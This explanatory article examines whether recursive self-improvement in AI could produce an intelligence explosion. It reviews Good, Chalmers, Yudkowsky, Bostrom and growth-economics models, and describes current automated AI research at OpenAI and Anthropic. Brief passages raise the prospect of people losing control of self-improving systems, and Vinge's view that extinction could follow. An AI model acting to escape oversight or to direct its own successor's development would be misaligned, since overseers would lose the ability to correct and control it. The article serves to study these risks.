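# Whether self-improving AI could cause a rapid intelligence explosion, and whether its proponents' motives matter to the answer

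## What an intelligence explosion is, and the two questions asked about it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of AI progress in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and each generation speeds up work on the next. Years of advances would happen in months or less. Nobody has observed an intelligence explosion, but the subject has moved from speculation into company planning because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic now hand much of their programming, and some of their research, to the AI systems they build.

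The evidence so far is thin. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of both companies, argues that preliminary evidence makes an explosion possible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the feedback is still too weak to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening.

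### Good's argument

The best-known version of the argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas, lists forerunners such as Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and a 1959 paper by Good himself. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that if people could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more money. They could then educate the machine, teach it about its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. At that point Good expected an "explosive" development in science, far faster than any before.

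Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its general form. It has four steps:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes every human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can. Since people designed the first one, it should be able to improve on their work.
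4. The improved machine could do the same again, and so on, until machine intelligence left human intelligence far behind.

Good never spelled out the repetition in the last step. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the argument depends on one AI creating a second, the second creating a third, and so on, with each better than the last at AI research in particular.

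Good's argument is hard to fault as far as the first better successor, mostly because his definition of the original machine already implies it. The weak point is his claim that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, because ever better machines need not arrive ever faster. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, a cleverer designer may need just as long to find it, or longer. Cunningham and colleagues argue in economic terms that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the feedback runs into a bottleneck, an input or task that limits total progress however much everything else grows. In 1962 Good himself allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling below the standard of gifted humans, although he thought the odds were against it.

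### The loop in a present-day laboratory

Good pictured one machine designing its replacement. In an AI company, the work is spread over many people, programs and computers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides this work into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing the research, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them.

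In one round of the loop, a researcher might pick a goal, such as a cheaper way to train the next model. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with limited supervision, would write the code, launch the experiments, watch for crashes and compare the results. The company would use the changes that work in its next training run. The new model would then replace the old one in the coding agents, so the next round would start with better agents.

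Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a small-scale version of this process that the company runs on every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and must make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. People set the goal and the measure of success in advance.

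People also still direct the self-improvement loop at full scale. OpenAI reports that its staff set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system. It also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of its agents' output. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the American research institute RAND Corporation, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

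Writers usually call this loop recursive self-improvement, but they use the term for quite different things. Anthropic uses it only for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously. Ord applies it to everything from AI that gives human researchers a little help to AI that does all the work, including cases where the gains soon taper off. His broad sense is more useful because it doesn't assume how much AI contributes or whether progress accelerates. In this sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI systems contribute to research that makes better AI systems, which then contribute more.

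*From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats the "self" in "self-improving" as purely structural, meaning that the process builds on its own results. These results can be better code and chip designs, better data, or a better division of labour among many AI systems, so no program has to rewrite itself.

The loop requires improvements that increase a system's capacity to improve, not just its performance on some task. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits this condition to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. A model that becomes better at translating poetry adds nothing to the loop unless the same change makes it a better researcher. For a similar reason, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that AI doing a rising share of the work does not by itself demonstrate a sustained process of self-improvement. Even if AI wrote all of a company's code, the next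 model might not arrive any sooner.

### The fast loop and the slow loop

AI systems can speed up their own development through software or hardware. Software here covers algorithms, data, code and the way a laboratory organises its research. Chan and colleagues explain that a company can put an improved system back to work on research almost immediately. Hardware is slower because, even if AI helps to design a better chip, somebody must manufacture it and build the data centre that houses it, which typically takes years. Cunningham and colleagues add a route through the wider economy, in which more capable AI raises output, which pays for more computing power.

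Ord calls the time for one trip round the loop the generation time. Chan and colleagues concentrate on a software-driven explosion partly because software has a short generation time. Such an explosion would come from better algorithms, data and code, with the stock of chips roughly fixed. If this is possible, an explosion need not wait for new factories. But a large training run can still take three months or more. Companies can upgrade an existing model without starting again, though nobody knows how far such upgrades can go. The software loop also runs on chips, so a shortage of them could hold it back.

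### Four outcomes

A working loop can change the pace of progress by a little or a lot. The table compares four outcomes by how many months software quality takes to double, with the number of human researchers and the stock of chips held fixed. Software quality is a combined measure of how capable and how efficient AI systems are. The starting figure of 4.5 months is the one Chan and colleagues use, based on estimates of how fast software improvements cut the computing power needed for training. The bottom row follows their calculation, and the other three rows use convenient numbers for illustration.

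| Outcome | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 9th | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off speed-up | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 28.5 |
| Steady growth | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 40.5 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration (each doubling 5% shorter) | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 33.3 |
| Explosion (each doubling 24% shorter) | 4.5 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 17.2 |

In a one-off speed-up, AI tools let a laboratory work one and a half times as fast, and the gain stops there. Most useful tools help a profession in this way.

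With people and chips held fixed, growth stays steady only if the extra research labour that AI supplies exactly offsets the rising difficulty of new discoveries. If AI supplies less than that, each doubling takes longer than the last and progress fades.

Self-sustaining acceleration is AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or computing power. The acceleration can be gradual. If each doubling of software quality took 5% less time than the last, progress would take about 45 doublings, or nearly seven years, to become ten times as fast. Software quality would by then have multiplied about 35 trillion times, and physical limits might well have ended the process first. Cunningham and colleagues also note that acceleration at one moment may not last, because bottlenecks can weaken the feedback.

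An intelligence explosion is self-sustaining acceleration with stronger feedback. By Chan and colleagues' figures, the pace of progress would rise more than tenfold in about 17 months, assuming that AI does all of the research and no other bottleneck appears. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. Self-sustaining acceleration is therefore necessary for a software-driven explosion but not sufficient.

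In the ninth column of doublings, the one-off speed-up and the mild acceleration both run at three months per doubling, so an observer would need a series of measurements of the pace to tell which was under way.

Some economists use "intelligence explosion" more strictly. Cunningham and colleagues use it to mean that AI capabilities become infinite in finite time, which is possible in a mathematical model but not in reality. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes such an infinity literally. He reads it as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before that point.

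Takeoff, a related term, is the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI. A fast takeoff takes months or less, while a slow one takes years or decades. An explosion could produce a fast takeoff, but it could also reach a limit before AI became vastly superhuman.

### Whether, how fast, when, and how it ends

Good's argument is about what would follow once a sufficiently capable machine existed, and it doesn't include a date for that machine. He did forecast dates separately. In 1962 he guessed 1978, and in his 1965 paper he called it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, a passage Vinge later quoted in *Technological Singularity* (1993). Both forecasts were wrong. This is evidence that Good underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build, but it hardly weakens his conditional claim about what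 such a machine could do.

How fast an explosion would be is a separate question from whether or when it would happen. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote that a month or two, or even a day or two, after superhuman intelligence arrived, the world would already be in a "Posthuman era". In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, reaching a tenfold pace takes almost a year and a half, starting from full automation. A person can think an explosion is possible but reject Vinge's timetable, or expect a fast explosion but only late in the century.

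An intelligence explosion could turn out well or badly. Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Vinge started from the same mechanism and considered human extinction a possible result. Chan and colleagues expect that an explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades, but warn that people could lose control of the systems or that a few actors could escape the usual checks on power. The pace of progress does not determine which outcome occurs, though a faster pace leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes.

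Life outside the laboratory might also change more slowly than the research does. Anthropic gives the example of a drug's effects over decades of use, which no amount of intelligence can reveal early.

### A question about machines and a question about people

The first question is whether the loop would accelerate. The answer depends on how thinking, research and machines work, and the evidence includes how much progress additional researchers add, how many experiments a discovery needs, which research tasks AI systems still fail at, and how long a training run must last. The second question is why people believe the loop would accelerate. The evidence for that includes their upbringing, hopes and fears, social circles and shareholdings. Critics who call the belief a religion or a sales pitch are addressing this second question.

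People came to mix the two questions partly because Vinge took Good's argument about machine design, renamed the event "the Singularity", and discussed it together with immortality and transcendence. AI companies with products to sell now forecast the acceleration themselves, so the TIME article *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) appeared under the question "Should we believe them?" People disagree about whether the answer should change anyone's estimate of what the machines will do.

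## The case from the nature of intelligence for a sudden takeoff

The oldest argument that the loop would accelerate is based on the nature of intelligence. Its defenders point out that intelligence is both the loop's product and its main input, so any gain in intelligence helps produce more. Most of them wrote before AI systems could do much useful programming, and they reasoned from brains, evolution, chess programs and computer chips.

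Two writers made Good's short argument explicit enough for critics to examine in detail. The philosopher David Chalmers set out its premises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked how much intelligence a machine would gain by using its existing intelligence to improve itself.

### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes three levels of machine. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he places as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

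1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have, such as a war, a shortage of energy or a decision not to build a successor. If a successor is too hard for them to design, no defeater is involved and one of the premises is false.

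Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it faster. The evolutionary argument is weaker. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligence might evolve on very few planets, and that only the inhabitants of those planets could draw the inference. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, a response to 26 commentaries on his article, Chalmers relied mainly on the simulation argument and gave evolution a secondary role.

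Some philosophers, such as John Searle, hold that a simulated brain might behave intelligently without understanding anything. Chalmers avoids this dispute by measuring intelligence by behaviour alone. A machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Some methods offer no obvious way to go beyond human intelligence. Parents cannot have smarter children by getting better at reproduction, and a perfect simulation of a brain is no smarter than the brain. Machine learning is what Chalmers calls an extendible method, because whoever trains a human-level system can then improve the learning process and run it for longer. The premise fits present practice well, since companies already train successive versions of their learning systems.

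Chalmers supports the third premise by rebuilding Good's argument as a chain. The chain starts with the first machine that is more intelligent than its creator, and δ (delta) is the gap between them. If each machine can design a successor at least δ better than itself, enough steps of that size must eventually produce superintelligence. If δ is a gain of 10%, and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, the chain needs 49 generations.

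Chalmers uses "soon after" to mean within decades, although he considers "within years" reasonable too. His conclusion alone is therefore compatible with a slow takeoff. To argue for a fast one, he adds a separate premise that machines beyond the human level would run on hardware much faster than brains. The 49 generations would take about half a century at a year each, but less than a year at a week each. The argument for a sudden takeoff therefore requires a short generation time, in Ord's term, as well as a chain of generations that continues.

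### The proportionality thesis

An assumption that Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis keeps the chain going: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Good relied on something like it without stating it. The thesis is much stronger than the common-sense idea that cleverer designers make better designs. Chalmers shows this with an example in which a 10% gain in one generation allows only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is still cleverer than its maker, but the total gain over the infinite series is about 21%.

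The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that ever smaller gains approach a limit. Chalmers answered that his definitions rule this out, because each machine in the chain must beat its maker by at least δ. That is correct, but McDermott can accept the definition and still deny that the next machine in the chain would exist. Chalmers grants this, and thinks the success of his argument may depend largely on the thesis. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries concentrated on it.

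The thesis could fail in other ways. There might be a limit to how intelligent anything can be, though it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped just below it. Design skill might also increase much more slowly than intelligence, so that a much more intelligent machine would be only a slightly better engineer.

Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability let Turing design a computer, while the average person designs nothing important. This comparison is suggestive at best, because Turing inherited the mathematics and electronics of his day, and the computer was not the product of his extra intelligence alone. He also did not design a mind better than his own, as the thesis requires.

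Chalmers can make the argument without the word "intelligence". He needs only an ability that helps a system build other systems with more of that ability, such as programming. If AI programmers could write better AI programmers, by large enough steps, programming ability would explode. Other abilities would rise too, to the extent that they correlate with programming ability. This version is easier to test than the general one, which assumes that abilities improve together. A machine might become far better at programming without becoming much better at medicine or diplomacy. Chalmers treats the strength of these correlations as an open question, although he expects enough of them to make an explosion interesting.

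A teacher once parodied Good's argument with one of the same form. It defines a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher at every kind of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Few people would expect one. One reason Chalmers gives for doubting it is that better teaching cannot raise the limited capacity of pupils' brains indefinitely. Yudkowsky thinks the same limit has held throughout human history, and that a self-improving machine would be free of it.

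### What a machine gains by working on itself

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treats machine self-improvement as a question of returns on investment rather than of whether it is possible. A system can apply its thinking to getting more computing power, running faster or finding better algorithms. Each of these gives it more or better thinking to use for further improvements. He calls the gains from this process the returns on cognitive reinvestment, and asks whether they are large enough to keep it going.

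He introduces the idea with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its course depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron led to. The reaction levels off if k is below 1 and grows until stopped if k is above 1.

The same arithmetic applies to improvements. Suppose an AI system makes one improvement to itself, and each improvement leads to an average of k more of the same size. If k is 0.9, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 and so on, which approaches 10. The table gives the running total for four values of k.

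| Further improvements per improvement (k) | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 50 rounds | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | 1,164 | no limit |

If k is 0.9, the total gain levels off at ten times the first gain, whereas at 1.1 it keeps growing without limit. After ten rounds the two totals still differ by a factor of less than three, so a small error in estimating k early on could cause a very large error in the long-run forecast.

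The Chicago reactor also shows why k alone does not determine how fast a reaction grows. Its k was 1.0006, and its output doubled about every two minutes until Fermi's team shut it down after 28 minutes. The growth was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay, and without them the reaction would have died away. Yudkowsky notes that with the same k from undelayed neutrons alone, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

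He expects a self-improving AI to pursue the quickest gains first. Suppose that building a chip factory multiplies an investment a hundredfold in a year, while changing code yields 0.1% in an hour. If the system can keep reinvesting the hourly gain, it will grow more than 6,000-fold in a year. An AI would therefore improve its software and rent existing computers before waiting for new factories.

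On this basis, Yudkowsky sorts opinions into three groups. In an "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1 because each further gain requires many times more work than the last. For example, if gains grow with the base-10 logarithm of work, a million units of work bring a gain of six, and adding those six units to the million raises the gain to only about 6.000003. In an "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1 and growth resembles that of the world economy, but faster. He attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In an "intelligence explosion", k is well above 1 and the delays are short. Yudkowsky holds this last view, though he is very unsure whether reaching superintelligence would take years, months, days or seconds.

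He also expects a fairly sharp divide between systems that stall and systems that take off. An optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can be run on its own code. It becomes somewhat faster but no better at finding speed-ups, so it stalls. A system just clever enough to make real improvements would soon be clever enough to make larger ones. This prediction is about a system working without outside help, so it doesn't settle how long people and AI systems might go on sharing the work, as they now do at OpenAI and Anthropic.

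Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he isn't arguing by analogy from uranium to minds, and he is right not to, because the two differ in an important way. In a reactor, the arrangement of the uranium sets k, and the number of neutrons hardly changes it, whereas every improvement to a self-improving system changes k. The improvement raises k by making the system a better researcher, but lowers it by using up one of the easier discoveries. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, a paper on PhilArchive, also objects that the two processes differ in nature. The reactor example shows why the threshold matters, but it gives no reason to think that AI systems are above it.

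### Why human history may be a poor guide

An obvious way to estimate k would be from the growth of human knowledge. Scientists have built on earlier discoveries for centuries, and this has produced fairly steady economic growth, not runaway growth. Yudkowsky replies that people have never been able to reinvest in the brain itself, whereas an AI could improve its own intelligence. Farming, printing and computers gave each generation more knowledge and better tools, but the brains using them kept essentially the same size, speed and design.

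Yudkowsky recalls raising a related point with the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose chart projected that computer chips would keep getting cheaper and faster at the same pace even after a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Yudkowsky asked why the pace would stay the same, since engineers working at human speed had set it and much faster engineers should break the trend.

Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that a regular pattern in the economy can vanish once a government changes the conditions that produced it. Lucas thought that predicting what happens next requires modeling the underlying causes. Hanson, by contrast, prefers to extend patterns that people have observed, because he thinks it is far too easy to invent causes that nobody can measure.

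Each is right about the other's weakness. Yudkowsky gives a good reason not to assume that the old pace would continue, but he admits that he lacks the data for quantitative predictions and argues only about the direction of the change.

A fixed amount of computing power could run more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed minds. Yudkowsky ranks these options and thinks that running more minds is the least productive, because no number of chimpanzees could do the work of one physicist. It is also the only option people can choose at present, by hiring more researchers. If he is right, a forecast that treats AI systems simply as additional human researchers will be too low.

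Some of the historical evidence counts against a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky reports that the number of scientific papers published worldwide doubles about every 27 years, while yearly progress in many fields may have stayed roughly constant. He suspects that the social side of science dilutes each person's contribution about as fast as new people arrive. He also mentions the less cynical explanation that later discoveries are harder. Better brains might overcome the social problem, but harder discoveries would slow an AI as well.

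### From apes to people

Most of the evidence in Yudkowsky's argument comes from the one case in which brains changed, the evolution of ape-like ancestors into people over several million years. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains and share most of their architecture, yet people have been to the Moon. A modest biological change seems to have had enormous practical effects.

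Yudkowsky's main inference is that intelligence does not become drastically harder to improve as it rises. If it did, the later steps of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones, but the step from *Homo erectus*, an early human species, to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from the more ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

The human brain's energy use, about a fifth of the body's total, supports the same conclusion. If extra thinking had stopped being worth the energy it used, any mutation that made the brain more efficient would have let it shrink and save energy. Brains grew instead, so better wiring must have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky concedes that we can infer very little from this about how much more valuable it became.

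His third piece of evidence comes from the mathematics of natural selection. A mutation that gives its carriers a 3% advantage in survival and reproduction has only about a 6% chance of spreading through the species, and in a population of 100,000 this takes about 768 generations. If each improvement to the brain had brought a much smaller advantage than the one before, most of them would have died out by chance and brain evolution would have stalled.

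Evolution did all this through random changes, without foresight. A self-improving AI would have a designer that became more capable with each improvement. The argument doesn't require increasing returns. Yudkowsky accepts that competition among early humans probably intensified selection for intelligence. If it did, the fossil record is consistent with steady returns on each unit of selection.

A weakness of this argument is that evolution selects for offspring, and only indirectly for better thinking. If everyone wanted the cleverest mate, for example, a slight mental edge may have led to many more offspring. Brains could then have kept evolving even as improvements in thinking became harder to find. Yudkowsky accepts this possibility but does not think it explains much. The difficulty of making further improvements may also be different for AI engineers than it was for evolution.

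Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disputed a different inference from the same history, that AI would jump from the level of an ape to that of a human as abruptly as our ancestors seem to have done. *Changing selection pressures argument*, a wiki article, summarises his reply. For most of our ancestors' history, evolution was not selecting for scientific ability or for passing on culture. Chimpanzees are poor scientists partly because being better at science would not have helped them. When these abilities became useful, evolution began selecting for them, and easy improvements that had been available for millions of years arrived in quick succession. AI developers select for useful abilities from the beginning, so they should make the easy improvements as they go, and progress should look smooth.

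*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies another difference between human evolution and AI training. An animal learns a great deal in its lifetime, but nearly all of it is lost at death, and only a tiny genetic change carries over. Once our ancestors could use culture to pass on what they had learned, that learning began to accumulate. AI training keeps what a system has learned after each small adjustment, so there is no comparable loss to eliminate.

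Yudkowsky had already considered a version of this worry, that language and writing may have given people a single enormous gain by letting knowledge build up, with no second gain of that kind available. He doubts that people have captured all of that gain, because they cannot copy skills directly from one brain to another, duplicate their best scientists or rewrite their own mental machinery, and an AI might do all three. But going from no shared knowledge to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the historical record cannot decide such questions, because some ten thousand generations of evolution in a world already shaped by culture have overwritten much of the evidence about what came first.

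Christiano's reply removes most of the reason to expect a sudden jump in AI merely because humans made one, but some of the case survives. Small changes to a brain can evidently have huge effects, and nothing in the record suggests a limit just above the ape level or just above ours. Developers might also miss a simple but powerful change for years and then find it, which would produce a jump. A comment under the forum question *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* points out that such changes probably existed for chimps, and that what matters is whether people would overlook their equivalents in AI.

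Smooth progress need not be slow, either. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay largely about Christiano's argument, notes that the continuous takeoff he expects would still be much faster than any mainstream view predicts. His reply concerns how smooth progress would be, so it has little bearing on the returns on reinvestment, and therefore on whether an explosion is possible.

### Solomonoff's series and Bostrom's formula

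Neither the proportionality thesis nor k specifies how quickly an intelligence explosion would happen. The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had proposed a timescale in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985), which Chalmers describes as the source of the argument for a "speed explosion". Suppose computer speed doubles every two years, and human-level AI systems take over designing new computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never exceeds four years.

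Mathematicians call such a rise to infinity before a fixed date a finite-time singularity, and no real process could complete it. Solomonoff's series also assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of work. Yudkowsky points out that the chip maker Intel had to increase its research effort exponentially to keep chips improving on schedule, so the intervals would not halve each time. He made the speed argument himself as a teenager, but by 2013 he thought better algorithms would matter far more than faster chips.

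Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the general version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each further unit of intelligence requires. Early on, people supply nearly all the effort. Once the system supplies most of it, optimization power rises with the system's own intelligence, and the outcome depends on recalcitrance.

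In the simplest case, optimization power equals intelligence, I. If recalcitrance is constant, the rate of change is proportional to I, so intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two cancel out and intelligence grows linearly. If recalcitrance halves whenever I doubles, the rate is proportional to I² and intelligence grows faster than exponentially. The table shows how many months each doubling would take if all three systems started at level 1 and improved at an initial rate of one level per year.

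| Recalcitrance | From 1 to 2 | From 2 to 4 | From 4 to 8 | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising with intelligence | 12 | 24 | 48 | linear |
| Constant | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | exponential |
| Falling as intelligence rises | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | runaway; infinite after 12 months |

Constant recalcitrance gives only steady growth. An explosion requires recalcitrance to fall, or optimization power to rise faster than intelligence. Bostrom thought recalcitrance might drop suddenly, for instance if a single missing insight had been holding a system back, or if large stocks of computers and text were already available when the system became able to use them.

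The formula is useful for sorting scenarios, but it can't be used to predict anything until someone measures recalcitrance separately. If we can only learn a system's recalcitrance by seeing how fast it improves under a given effort, the formula restates that observation.

### Evidence, analogy and the missing unit

The best-supported part of the cognitive case is that minds could be much better than ours. Human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible, even though neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Yudkowsky calculates from such figures that physics would allow thinking at least a million times faster than ours, at which rate a year of thought would take 31 seconds. He adds that most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, which suggests that our brains are not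 optimally designed. None of this shows how hard it would be to improve on human intelligence.

The evidence on how hard it is to increase intelligence comes from a single evolutionary history. It counts against a sharp rise in difficulty between apes and humans. Applying this to AI requires assuming that difficulty increases in a similar way for engineers and that the pattern continues beyond the human level. This is still an argument by analogy, though a more serious one than the comparisons to the reactor or Turing's computer.

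These works offer no direct evidence for the proportionality thesis, because nobody had yet seen a series of minds each designing the next. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) considers the argument's growth assumptions scientifically implausible. Chalmers and Yudkowsky could fairly answer that the opposite assumption, that difficulty starts to rise steeply right at the human level, would need evidence too.

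Testing the thesis would first require deciding what "proportionate" means. Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another. Suppose that successive machines score 10, 20, 40 and 80, a gain of 100% each time. On a scale that uses the base-2 logarithm of each score, the same machines score 3.3, 4.3, 5.3 and 6.3, and the percentage gain shrinks with each generation.

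IQ doesn't help, because it measures a person's position relative to other people, so a 10% gain has no fixed meaning. Chess has a better scale, Elo, but it has a similar problem. Yudkowsky puts Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, at around 2,700 Elo, and Deep Rybka 3, a later program that used about a fifth of the computing power, at 3,202. That improvement is a 19% gain in rating, but because Elo is logarithmic, the same improvement means that Rybka should score about 18 points for every one Deep Blue scores in games between them.

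The choice of scale stops mattering only if the same unit measures the loop's input and output. A suitable unit would be research output, meaning how quickly a system with a fixed stock of chips finds improvements to systems like itself. The thesis could then be tested by checking whether a generation that finds improvements 10% faster than the last designs a successor that gains another 10%, even though the easiest improvements have already been found. The answer depends on how quickly discoveries get harder, which economists have measured in other fields.

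## The case from research economics: AI researchers multiplying faster than discoveries get harder

Economists judge how quickly discoveries get harder by comparing the growth of a field's research effort with the growth of its results, as Bloom, Jones and colleagues did in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Chan and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that, as fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development used up their easier discoveries, each needed substantially more research labour to keep progressing at the same rate.

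Most proponents of an intelligence explosion now accept that each improvement in AI will be harder to find than the last. They argue that the number of researchers could grow faster than the difficulty of making discoveries. In the economy as a whole, the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but a company whose researchers are AI systems could double their number by halving the computing power each one needs.

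### The growth equation

The model behind this argument comes from the economist Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, who devised it in 1995 to describe innovation in a whole economy. Applied to AI, it reads:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and E is the effective research workforce, meaning all the research labour available, counted in equivalent human researchers. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is easier to interpret:

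growth rate of A = E^λ ÷ A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures the returns to adding researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number raises the rate by only 41%, because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

The exponent β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the pace of improvement the same workforce can sustain. If β is 0, discoveries get no harder, and a negative β would mean they get easier.

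In these terms, Bloom and colleagues found that β is above zero. Cunningham and colleagues report that this holds in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and that studies of software and AI algorithms have found the same. So with a fixed number of human researchers, progress in AI would slow.

A positive β does not by itself rule out an explosion, because the workforce may grow enough to compensate. Suppose chip makers must double their research staff every ten years to keep chip performance doubling every two years. Ideas are getting harder to find, since the same rate of progress takes ever more people, but each doubling of staff still comes with five doublings of performance. The number of performance doublings per doubling of staff is called the returns to research effort, or r, and it equals λ/β when progress is steady. Here r is 5. If performance doubled only every 20 years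 with the same growth in staff, r would be 0.5.

### Why the threshold is 1

In an ordinary industry, the workforce grows for reasons outside the equation, such as hiring budgets. With full automation, better software produces a larger workforce. Chan and colleagues work out this relationship for two simplified kinds of progress.

Suppose first that every software improvement reduces the computing power needed to run AI systems. If each AI researcher needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many, so E rises in proportion to A. The paper cites estimates by Cottier and colleagues that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. At those rates, a fixed budget would pay for a hundred times as many AI researchers after between eight months and two years. However, some of that fall came from cheaper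 chips, which would not contribute to a software-driven explosion.

Now suppose instead that every improvement reduces the compute needed for training. The company can then train a more capable system on the same chips. Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the number of researchers, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

Both kinds of progress give E = kA, where k is a fixed number. Substituting this into the growth equation gives:

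dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = k^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

growth rate of A = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent in the last line is positive, and the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If the two are equal, so that r = 1, the growth rate stays constant.

The same result can be understood as a staffing problem. If r is 1.39, the workforce must grow by 65% to keep progress steady while software quality doubles. But that doubling provides 100% more AI researchers, so the next one arrives sooner. If r were 0.9, steady progress would require 116% more researchers for each doubling, so progress would slow if the workforce only doubled.

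This is Bostrom's formula, with E^λ as optimization power and A^β as recalcitrance. Economists can try to estimate both exponents from data.

### The same threshold from a different model

Mikhail Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, derives a similar threshold from the effects of a single small improvement in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). He divides the research productivity the improvement adds by the productivity lost because the next discoveries are harder. He calls the result a reproduction number, and its threshold is 1, the same as for k in Yudkowsky's reactor comparison.

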